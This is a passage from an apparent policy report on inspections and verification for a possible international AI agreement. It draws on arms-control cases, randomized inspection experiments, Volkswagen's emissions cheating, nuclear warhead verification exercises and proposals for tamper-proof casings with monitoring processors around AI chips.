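The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a remedy for some of these problems by letting members request challenge inspections, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's news archive records a rehearsal in the United States in August 2001, but no member is known to have requested a real inspection.

The voting rules do not explain this, because the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The council has 41 members, so a suspected state would need 31 votes to block a request.

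The accuser's incentives probably matter more. A government that names a site may have to reveal how it came to suspect it, and so expose an informant or a surveillance method. Its suspicion may also be wrong, or the host may remove the evidence before the inspectors arrive and then benefit from a clean report. The accused state can respond with a challenge of its own. The accuser bears these risks alone, although every member benefits if the inspection succeeds. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

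Governments also have gentler options than a challenge inspection, such as asking for clarification or inviting the OPCW to give technical help. In Syria, the OPCW was already investigating alleged attacks with the government's consent. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should nevertheless have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. Inspecting those sites might have tested the intelligence behind the strikes, and a Syrian refusal would have clearly violated the Convention. Neither outcome would have protected anyone from the next attack unless other governments were prepared to act on it.

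The threat of a challenge is probably a weak deterrent, because nobody has carried it out in almost thirty years, even against states openly accused of violations. Designers of an AI agreement could avoid much of this problem by choosing some short-notice visits by public lottery, as in the inspection schedules that von Stengel analysed. Then nobody would have to make an accusation or explain where a suspicion came from.

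### Violations that nobody stopped

Access could have exposed Iraq's secret plants or the Soviet biological programme. It helps less when other governments already know about a violation and do too little about it, which was Iklé's concern in 1961.

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and by 2014 international teams had overseen the removal or destruction of the stocks it declared. In March 2017 its air force used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could at first determine only whether an attack had taken place, and its members created a team to identify those responsible only in 2018, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). The team named the Syrian air force in April 2020. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical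 Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. The penalty was mild for a government fighting for its survival, and Russia, its ally, could veto any stronger one in the Security Council. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the members restored the rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". The change was the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

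Inspectors had doubted Syria's original chemical weapons declaration for years, but they learned what was missing only after Bashar al-Assad fell and a new government showed them. In September 2026 the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), published by the Syrian state news agency, describes the weapons as previously undeclared.

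North Korea's refusal of the special inspection in 1993 was also public. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. China was reluctant to punish its neighbour and the United States feared a war that could have devastated Seoul, and more inspectors would not have changed either country's position.

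When the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran responded by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Rauf. The bombing that followed the next finding seriously damaged the enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections, and the IAEA could no longer monitor the uranium. An attack on a forbidden AI data centre could have a similar result. It might destroy the chips and the activity logs but leave a copied model intact, and the owner would have little reason to admit inspectors afterwards.

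### What a handful of cases can prove

Iraq before 1991 shows that inspectors confined to declared sites can miss a large weapons programme, and North Korea shows that a detected violation does not necessarily bring effective punishment. But six or seven well-known cases cannot show how often either happens. Analysts remember them because something went wrong, and violations that nobody discovered are missing from the record. The Soviet and Syrian programmes became clear largely because their governments fell.

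It is also hard to tell cause from effect. North Korea expelled its inspectors when it was ready to make plutonium again, Iran restricted access after the United States abandoned their agreement, and Russia suspended New START during a war. In each case, worsening relations could have damaged both the inspections and the rule, even if neither affected the other. A fair test would compare similar disputes with and without access, but governments don't assign inspections at random.

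Changes within one country are more informative. Iran had the same government and many of the same nuclear sites before and after February 2021, so there is little doubt that the IAEA lost its knowledge of centrifuge production because it lost access to the workshops. It is much harder to establish whether Iran built more centrifuges because nobody was watching, since the evidence would have been in the workshops.

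## Field experiments with inspections of firms

Domestic regulators, unlike treaty inspectorates, sometimes choose at random which firms to inspect. The inspected and uninspected firms should then be alike on average before the inspections, so a later difference between them is probably due to the inspections. Economists have used this random selection to study workplace safety, pollution and tax evasion.

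### Injuries after a safety inspection

Safety inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, which makes simple comparisons misleading. Inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others, and injuries usually become less frequent after a bad year whether or not an inspector visits. From 1996 to 2006, California's regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not chosen.

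After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explains that inspectors often make a firm keep fuller injury logs, so a useful visit can appear to cause injuries. The economists therefore used workers' compensation claims, which an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the inspections did not seem to harm the firms. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 per cent of the others.

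A US Department of Labor review rates this evidence as only moderate. The economists did not have the list the regulator drew names from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected workplaces to visit.

The same economists later studied a federal programme that covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. This time they had complete records of the lottery that selected workplaces for inspection. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that selection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over the year of selection and the next three. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance.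 The study also did not cleanly compare inspected with uninspected workplaces, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of those selected and visited about a quarter of the others within three years.

The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection carried out led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years. This figure covers a longer period than the 3 per cent estimate and probably also corrects for visits to workplaces that the lottery had not selected. The 3 per cent estimate is the stricter test, because the economists committed to that analysis in advance. Inspections still seem worthwhile, since each one cost the government about $3,400 and, on the more cautious estimate, prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury avoided.

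These trials measured what happened at workplaces after an inspection. As Levine told Congress, the California study could not show whether the threat of an inspection made other workplaces safer.

### Self-reports and warning letters in Norway

A Norwegian experiment tested the effect of such a threat and how honestly firms report on themselves. In 2007 the country's environmental agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products. About 2,000 firms imported such goods from Asia, and the agency had hardly checked them before. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) describes the experiment, which Telle helped the agency set up. A lottery determined which firms were inspected and which received a form to fill in and send back. The inspectors filled in the same form on site, so the main difference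 was who answered the questions.

The agency found violations in 54 per cent of its 114 on-site audits but in 30 per cent of the 420 self-audits. Because of the lottery, the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups. Self-audits therefore missed about 44 per cent of violators, or more if inspectors also missed some. Some firms may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied, but a verifier who relied on their declarations would still have been wrong.

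Audits also seemed to improve firms' later compliance. The agency found violations at 41 per cent of firms it had not audited the year before, compared with 26 per cent of firms it had audited. The rate was 28 percentage points lower after an on-site audit and 12 points lower after a self-audit. These figures may overstate the improvement, because most of the audits were self-audits, and a firm that had seen the form before might have learned which answers would avoid attention.

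The threat of an audit alone had no measurable deterrent effect. Before the audits began, the agency wrote to randomly chosen firms to say that it would audit more importers and might report serious violations to the police. It later found violations at 41 per cent of the firms that received the letter and 33 per cent of those that did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but deterrence would have lowered the rate among firms that received the letter. Telle also cites disappointing results from tax experiments. In Denmark, letters announcing a 50 or 100 per cent chance of an audit had surprisingly small effects, and in Minnesota, high earners reported much less tax after receiving a warning letter.

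Telle's explanation is that the Norwegian agency usually warns a firm after a first violation and penalises only firms that ignore the warning. A firm can therefore wait to comply until after an inspection. In the deterrence formula, q is close to zero for a first offence, so raising p adds almost no deterrence. Raising p would have just as little effect under an AI agreement whose members always gave a violator time to correct its first breach.

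Telle suggests improving self-reports more cheaply by requiring the firm to hire a consultant to conduct or approve them. The Indian state of Gujarat has had a similar system since 1996, and experience there shows that the outcome depends heavily on who hires the consultant.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly report by a private auditor, who visits three times and measures pollution in the air and water. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The formal safeguards are strict, and an auditor who files false reports can lose their licence. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

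In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years. They chose an auditor for each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the readings. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, and the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees while the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

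Near the end, the engineers repeated readings at plants in both groups. The first two rows of this table concern particles in chimney smoke, and the last covers eight air and water pollutants:

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in auditors' readings over engineers' | 29 points | 5 points |

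Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as meeting the limit for particles, although 59 per cent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Many auditors seem to have invented a figure just below the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system hid roughly two in three violations, compared with one in seven under the reformed system. In the sampling formula, this is equivalent to recognising only a third of violations, so the regulator would have needed three times as many audits to compensate.

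Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The experiment could not establish which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group received the rest of the reform without the bonus.

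About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. These penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which happened to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

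J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. Random assignment protects against auditors who want to please their next customer, but not against two parties who both gain from a false report. *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* describes such collusion in Norway, where tax officials normally check workers' earnings against employers' reports. Random on-site audits of 2,462 firms produced evidence that some employers and workers were evading tax together. Similarly, a regulator who compared a cloud company's records with its customers' records could miss a forbidden training run if the company and a customer both falsified them.

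### More visits or better-chosen ones

At the same time, the researchers tested whether Gujarat's regulator could reduce pollution simply by inspecting more often. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

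The extra visits had little effect because they mostly went to plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish severely. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those they expected to pollute most ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, and the regulator seldom punished anyone else severely. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that visits chosen by the staff reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That ratio comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits, which the researchers measured directly.

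The two Gujarat experiments are easy to compare because they involved the same regulator, at the same time and in the same industries. Inspecting plants more often achieved little, but more truthful information led the worst polluters to cut their emissions. The staff's judgement was also far from perfect. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator still knew too little about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

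Better targeting would probably help American safety inspectors as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that state and federal inspectors reach less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year and tend to choose those with bad records. But a workplace that was dangerous two years ago may have improved since, or may ignore inspectors. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most. Sending inspectors where the software predicted the most injuries would have worked almost as well.

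Targeting inspections is compatible with the game-theoretic case for random ones, because the two serve different purposes. Random visits give an unbiased estimate of how many firms break a rule, and no firm can be sure of avoiding them. Targeted visits catch more violators per visit if the inspector has good information, though a clever violator may learn to look harmless. An AI inspectorate should probably do both, with most visits going to the largest or most suspicious data centres and the rest chosen by lottery. The random visits would also show whether the inspectorate's suspicions were accurate.

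### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Inspectors can have full access to the right object and still get a false result. For years Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests, which regulators ran in a laboratory with the car's driven wheels on rollers. The test followed a published sequence of speeds, and the steering wheel stayed almost still. Software in the cars detected the test from the steering, speed, running time and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls up during the test and down on the road.

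Volkswagen's fraud came to light through tests on the road. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit research group, drove three diesel cars on Californian roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment probably did not cause the high readings.

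Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models. By then it had sold about 11 million cars with the cheating software worldwide, and the cars had been polluting for years. The company later pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and paid billions of dollars in penalties.

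The laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars gave precise, repeatable measurements, but they did not measure emissions in normal driving. An enclosure at a data centre would have a similar weakness if it operated only during inspections. Within days of Volkswagen's cheating becoming public, the American environmental regulator told manufacturers that it would add tests without describing them in advance. An AI verifier that tests chips or models could also vary its tests and keep some of them secret, or take samples from ordinary use.

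### Announced and unannounced visits to drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with factories abroad. It usually inspects domestic factories unannounced but has often given foreign ones notice. According to Food Safety Tech's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, the agency makes about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, and the foreign firms have often had weeks to prepare. Emergo by UL's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections* explains that notice helps to ensure that the factory is making something when the inspectors arrive, which is important when they have travelled a long way.

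The best-known comparison comes from India, where the FDA tried short-notice and unannounced visits in 2014 and 2015. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections ending in the most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent. This suggests that advance notice had allowed factories to hide many problems. But the FDA did not assign the visits at random, so a change in the inspectors or in the factories they chose could also have raised the share.

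In a 2022 spending bill, Congress ordered a new pilot in India and China, which it expanded the following year, according to RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections*. RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* reported that visits had restarted in India while COVID-19 restrictions still prevented them in China. GAO, the audit office of Congress, urged the FDA to follow leading practices in designing the pilot, such as deciding beforehand how to judge the results. Deciding this beforehand would have made the earlier Indian trial much more informative.

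Comparisons between foreign and domestic factories cannot show what a surprise visit adds, because the factories differ in many ways besides the notice they receive. The reported results also conflict. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* states that foreign sites had more than twice as many serious deficiencies even with notice, whereas DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections* quotes a GAO finding that deficiency levels were similar. The figures may cover different years or products.

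The FDA nevertheless announced on 6 May 2025 that it would extend unannounced inspections beyond India and China, so that foreign companies in any country would face the same scrutiny as American ones, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025). That decision is reasonable even on weak evidence, because the main drawback of unannounced inspections is an occasional wasted journey. Inspectors would rarely waste a journey to a data centre, since the chips are expensive and rarely stand idle.

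### From ordinary firms to AI developers and rival states

The result about false reports probably applies most widely. Norwegian importers and Gujarati auditors misreported for modest gains, and a company or government hiding a valuable AI system would have a much stronger reason to misreport. Declarations about AI chips therefore need physical checks, and the inspectors should not depend on the prover for their next contract.

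The improvements in behaviour are less likely to carry over to AI. Many of the firms in these trials were probably careless or badly informed, and an inspector could help by pointing out a missing guard rail. Telle notes that Norwegian officials use audits to teach firms about the rules and about cleaner technology. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model already knows it is breaking the rules, so inspections would mainly show it where inspectors look. The trials also measured average outcomes, such as a 9 per cent fall in injuries. That is a clear success for a safety regulator, but the same fall in forbidden training runs would be close to failure if a single run could do great harm.

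The firms could not refuse to take part. Domestic inspectors have legal rights of entry, backed by courts, fines and, in Gujarat, the power to disconnect a factory's electricity. Few states can do anything comparable to a powerful rival. These trials show what inspectors achieve once they are inside, and therefore provide no evidence on whether a rival state would let them in or accept a penalty afterwards.

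AI developers are subject to national law, so a regulator could copy the Gujarat reforms by choosing the auditor, paying from a common fund and repeating some of the checks. But the market is much smaller, with only a handful of leading AI developers and few outsiders able to audit them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Even if assigned at random, an auditor with three possible clients, some of which may also be possible employers, would have reasons to be lenient. Inspectors from rival states, by contrast, have little reason to be lenient but may be too ready to find a violation.

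There are too few AI developers to repeat these experiments by randomly inspecting some companies and not others, but a regulator could randomise which of each company's data centres it visits, in which weeks and with how much notice. It could then compare operators' declarations with inspectors' findings, as Norway's agency did, and learn within a year or two how far to trust the declarations.

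## Laboratory tests of seals, enclosures and information barriers

An inspector who returns to a sealed room can skip a recount only if she knew what was in the room when she closed it, there was no other way in, and the intact seal on the door is the one she attached. Engineers have worked hardest on the seal, but establishing the room's contents and ruling out other entrances have caused at least as much trouble in practice.

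### Seals and casings

A seal can reveal tampering, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a loop of stranded wire whose ends meet inside a small copper and brass capsule. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* says that the capsule's two halves have unique markings on the inside. An inspector checks the wire, cuts it and takes the seal to headquarters, where specialists confirm that it is genuine. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have built a prototype seal from a material that "bruises" when someone tampers with it, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. The bruise is meant to stop an intruder from opening a seal and then repairing it.

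A tamper-evident casing applies the same principle to a whole device, according to a review of casings for AI chips in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). The casing can be fairly simple because it needs no battery or means of destroying anything, but someone has to inspect it in person.

A tamper-responsive casing reacts to tampering automatically. In one common design, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a battery-powered circuit continuously measures its electrical properties. Cutting through the wall changes the reading, which triggers the device to erase its secret keys or destroy the chip. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers or unusual temperatures.

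A third type of casing generates the secret key from its own physical properties. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, because it depends on tiny irregularities that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce. The device might measure a conductive mesh in the wall and convert the readings into a key whenever it needs one. Opening the casing alters the mesh, so the device can no longer produce the right key or sign statements with it. This design needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest adding active sensors, which can respond in milliseconds.

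Manufacturers have enclosed small security processors in this way for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard that covers such protection. AI chips are harder to enclose, mainly because of their heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which air or liquid has to carry through a boundary that is supposed to have no holes. One possible solution is to circulate liquid in a closed loop inside the casing and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall.

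The casing could surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger casings are quicker to design but harder to keep shut, because failed chips may need replacing. If each chip had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, a casing around one chip would usually stay closed all year, but a sealed rack of 72 chips would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of a year without a failure. Designers could include spare chips so that the rack kept working without being opened. An attacker who broke into a larger casing would also gain access to more chips at once.

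### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tested seals and an information barrier together in a mock inspection of a nuclear weapon, held in Norway in June 2009. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make bombs, so foreign inspectors may not examine a warhead even if its owner is willing to show it. The two countries therefore swapped roles. The Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's plutonium core (UK-Norway Initiative, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative*, 2010).

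The inspectors never saw the core, so they had to track it by elimination. They first swept the rooms with radiation monitors, in case the Norwegian hosts had hidden another source, and put seals inside the building. At each stage of the dismantling, the hosts presented a closed container that they said held the core, and an information barrier checked it. Any other container could leave only if it showed no radiation. The inspectors then swept the rooms again. If the barrier's result was correct and nothing radioactive had left by another route, the core had to be in the declared container.

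The barrier consisted of a germanium detector and a box of electronics. The box compared the energies of the gamma rays with those of the declared material, showed a green or red light, and deleted the data. The inspectors used it four times and got a green light each time.

The host has to be sure that such a box does not leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged its light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, calls the first check certification and the second authentication. Britain and Norway designed the box together, using standard parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, an inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine the one removed. In the exercise, however, the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment the host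 supplied.

The host also supplied the seals, so the inspectors added a dab of adhesive containing glitter to each one and photographed the random pattern. Later they switched between old and new photographs on a screen, which showed any change very clearly. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, the vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and checking so many seals took a long time. The host had problems too, because the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have made measurements unsupervised.

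Both teams finished with high confidence, despite what they called obvious weaknesses in the technology and security arrangements. Their confidence is weak evidence because the host was very cooperative. The participants also identified several points at which a dishonest host might have diverted material.

A less helpful host made inspection much harder. In December 2010 the British played the host at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, with instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. In a second paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments report that the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not find out how the containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge how well a seal would protect a container, and they ended the exercise without a workable plan for using the barrier.

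Scientists tried the barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed its analysis to make it more accurate, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. Britain and Norway still described it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

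Even a perfect information barrier of this kind would show only that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, not that the plutonium came from a weapon. A dishonest host could dismantle a dummy containing some plutonium and keep the real weapon. Britain and Norway call this the initialisation problem, and none of their methods solved it. The inspectors asked for documents on the weapon's history, but a host could forge those.

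### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Inspectors could partly solve the initialisation problem by comparing each warhead with one they already believe is real, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. This would also catch subtler cheating than a test for a few agreed properties, because a host who knows that test's thresholds knows which fakes would pass. But the comparison requires a detailed image of a secret object, and an electronic barrier might leak it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the image.

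Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly were too. Bob still doesn't know how many marbles the bags held, because he never learned how many were in the last two buckets before Alice added them. If Alice had made one pair unequal to hide a difference between the bags, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair until last.

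Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version with neutrons instead of marbles (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). At the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a generator sent a beam of neutrons through a test object towards seven detectors. Each detector was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid that was ready to boil. A neutron that struck a droplet could turn it into a lasting, visible bubble, so a tube could add up several exposures. The tubes contained no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could use for spying.

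Suppose each tube would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way, but at one position the reference object lets through only enough neutrons for 500. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes that tube until it has about 700 bubbles. An object that matches the reference adds about 500 more, for a total of about 1,200. The host prepares the other tubes the same way, so with a matching object the inspector sees about 1,200 bubbles in each tube, which she could have predicted without measuring the object. If a fake let through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles at that position, the total there would be about 1,300.

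The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, which is 22 for a count of 500 and 35 for a count of 1,200. If the host could load exactly 700 bubbles every time, the totals would vary by only 22, and an inspector who saw enough totals could infer that the object contributed 500. Because the host also uses neutrons to load the tubes, the first 700 bubbles vary too, and the total varies by 35 regardless of the object.

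A host could try to cheat by preparing a set of tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which set to use with which object. With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of getting the pairing it wants. The inspector can repeat the test with new tubes, and Glaser (2015) puts her confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. If there are n objects, including the reference, and the measurement misses a mismatch with probability β, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is at most

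1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19 per cent. Cheating could also reveal the host's secrets, because a mismatch leaves a partial image of the object in the tubes. An honest host who prepared the tubes badly could reveal them in the same way.

Philippe and colleagues used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a cover in place of warheads. They tested one matching pattern and four fakes, with ten exposures of about four minutes for each. The score in this table measures how far the seven totals were from the expected 1,191 bubbles, and should average about 7 for a matching object:

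| Object under the cover | Score | Probability of a score at least this high if the object matches |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right sides swapped | 453.4 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were easy to detect. The last one fails if the two sides accept a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but passes if they accept only 1 per cent. A longer exposure that produced four times as many bubbles should increase the excess over 7 roughly fourfold, which would make the substitution obvious.

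This experiment was a good demonstration of the principle, but it was far from a test on warheads. The objects contained no nuclear material, and the experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. Evidence for more realistic cases comes from simulations. In the 2012 simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified bomb core, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposes a related method that examines an object's shape and isotopes together. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulates another related method, which uses slower neutrons to examine the fissile part.

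None of these methods removes the need for physical access. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass the test. The inspectors therefore have to choose a real warhead and make sure that nobody swaps it beforehand. Philippe and colleagues assume that the two sides have already agreed on how to guard the objects and monitor the site.

### A monitor and an AI chip in the same casing

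An AI developer may likewise want to prove something about its work without revealing the details. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a secure casing with a second, much simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can monitor the data and instructions passing in either direction. It can also encrypt data and sign statements with a secret key.

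Suppose 10,000 such chips train a model. Their guarantee processors record how much computing each chip does, exchange the figures in encrypted form and add them up. They then issue a signed statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the total. The processors could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a run that exceeds the limit. Either the chip's owner or a group of states could have the power to change the rules.

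The casing has to enclose both processors, because if it protected only the guarantee processor, the owner could feed that processor false data about the chip's work. The position of the boundary also affects how much computing encryption takes, since any data that crosses it must be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take computing equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take 3 per cent, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network 0.5 per cent. These figures are rough, but they are a reason to include the memory, and perhaps several chips, in the casing.

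The initialisation problem applies here too, because a casing cannot show whether someone put a rigged processor inside before closing it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the processor's design and letting all the parties monitor the supply chain. Inspectors could also pick finished processors at random and compare scans of them with the design. Comparing scans is much more practical for a small, simple processor than for an AI chip. Another safeguard is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept an answer only when at least two agree.

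### Claims about the past and promises about the future

How strong the casing must be depends on what the owner wants to prove. Suppose a state says in June that its chips have done no forbidden training since January. An inspector can believe the records that the guarantee processors signed if the casings are intact, and can reject the records of any chip whose casing has been opened and demand an explanation. Tamper evidence is therefore enough to check this claim, provided that nobody can open many casings without leaving traces.

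Tamper evidence can deter a state from cheating covertly, but it is not enough to make a promise about future conduct credible. A state that promised never to exceed a training limit could comply for two years, then openly cut the casings, remove the guarantee processors and use the chips as it liked. The other parties would see the damage, but that would not stop the training. To make the promise credible, the casing has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor, so that a government that openly breaks the agreement loses the chips.

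Petrie and Aarne suggest two main ways to disable a chip. Capacitors in the casing could send a destructive surge of voltage through the chip, and it might be possible to add them to existing hardware. Alternatively, manufacturers could build thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches into the chip and design it to stop working when they change state.

Owners would worry about false alarms. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per year would destroy 100 working chips annually. Owners might also fear that a rival could set off the mechanism from abroad. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Some risk of remote interference would remain, because the guarantee processor could still block the chip if it did not receive a required update.

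### Cost, timing and prototypes

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think an acceptable system might add 1 to 2 per cent to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent if senior leaders strongly supported it. These are targets, and it is hard to know whether engineers could meet them until someone builds the whole system.

Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would give the best security but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so protected chips would displace them at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer seriously starts work. If work began in December 2026, that would be between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if chip production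 grew more slowly, because older chips would stay important.

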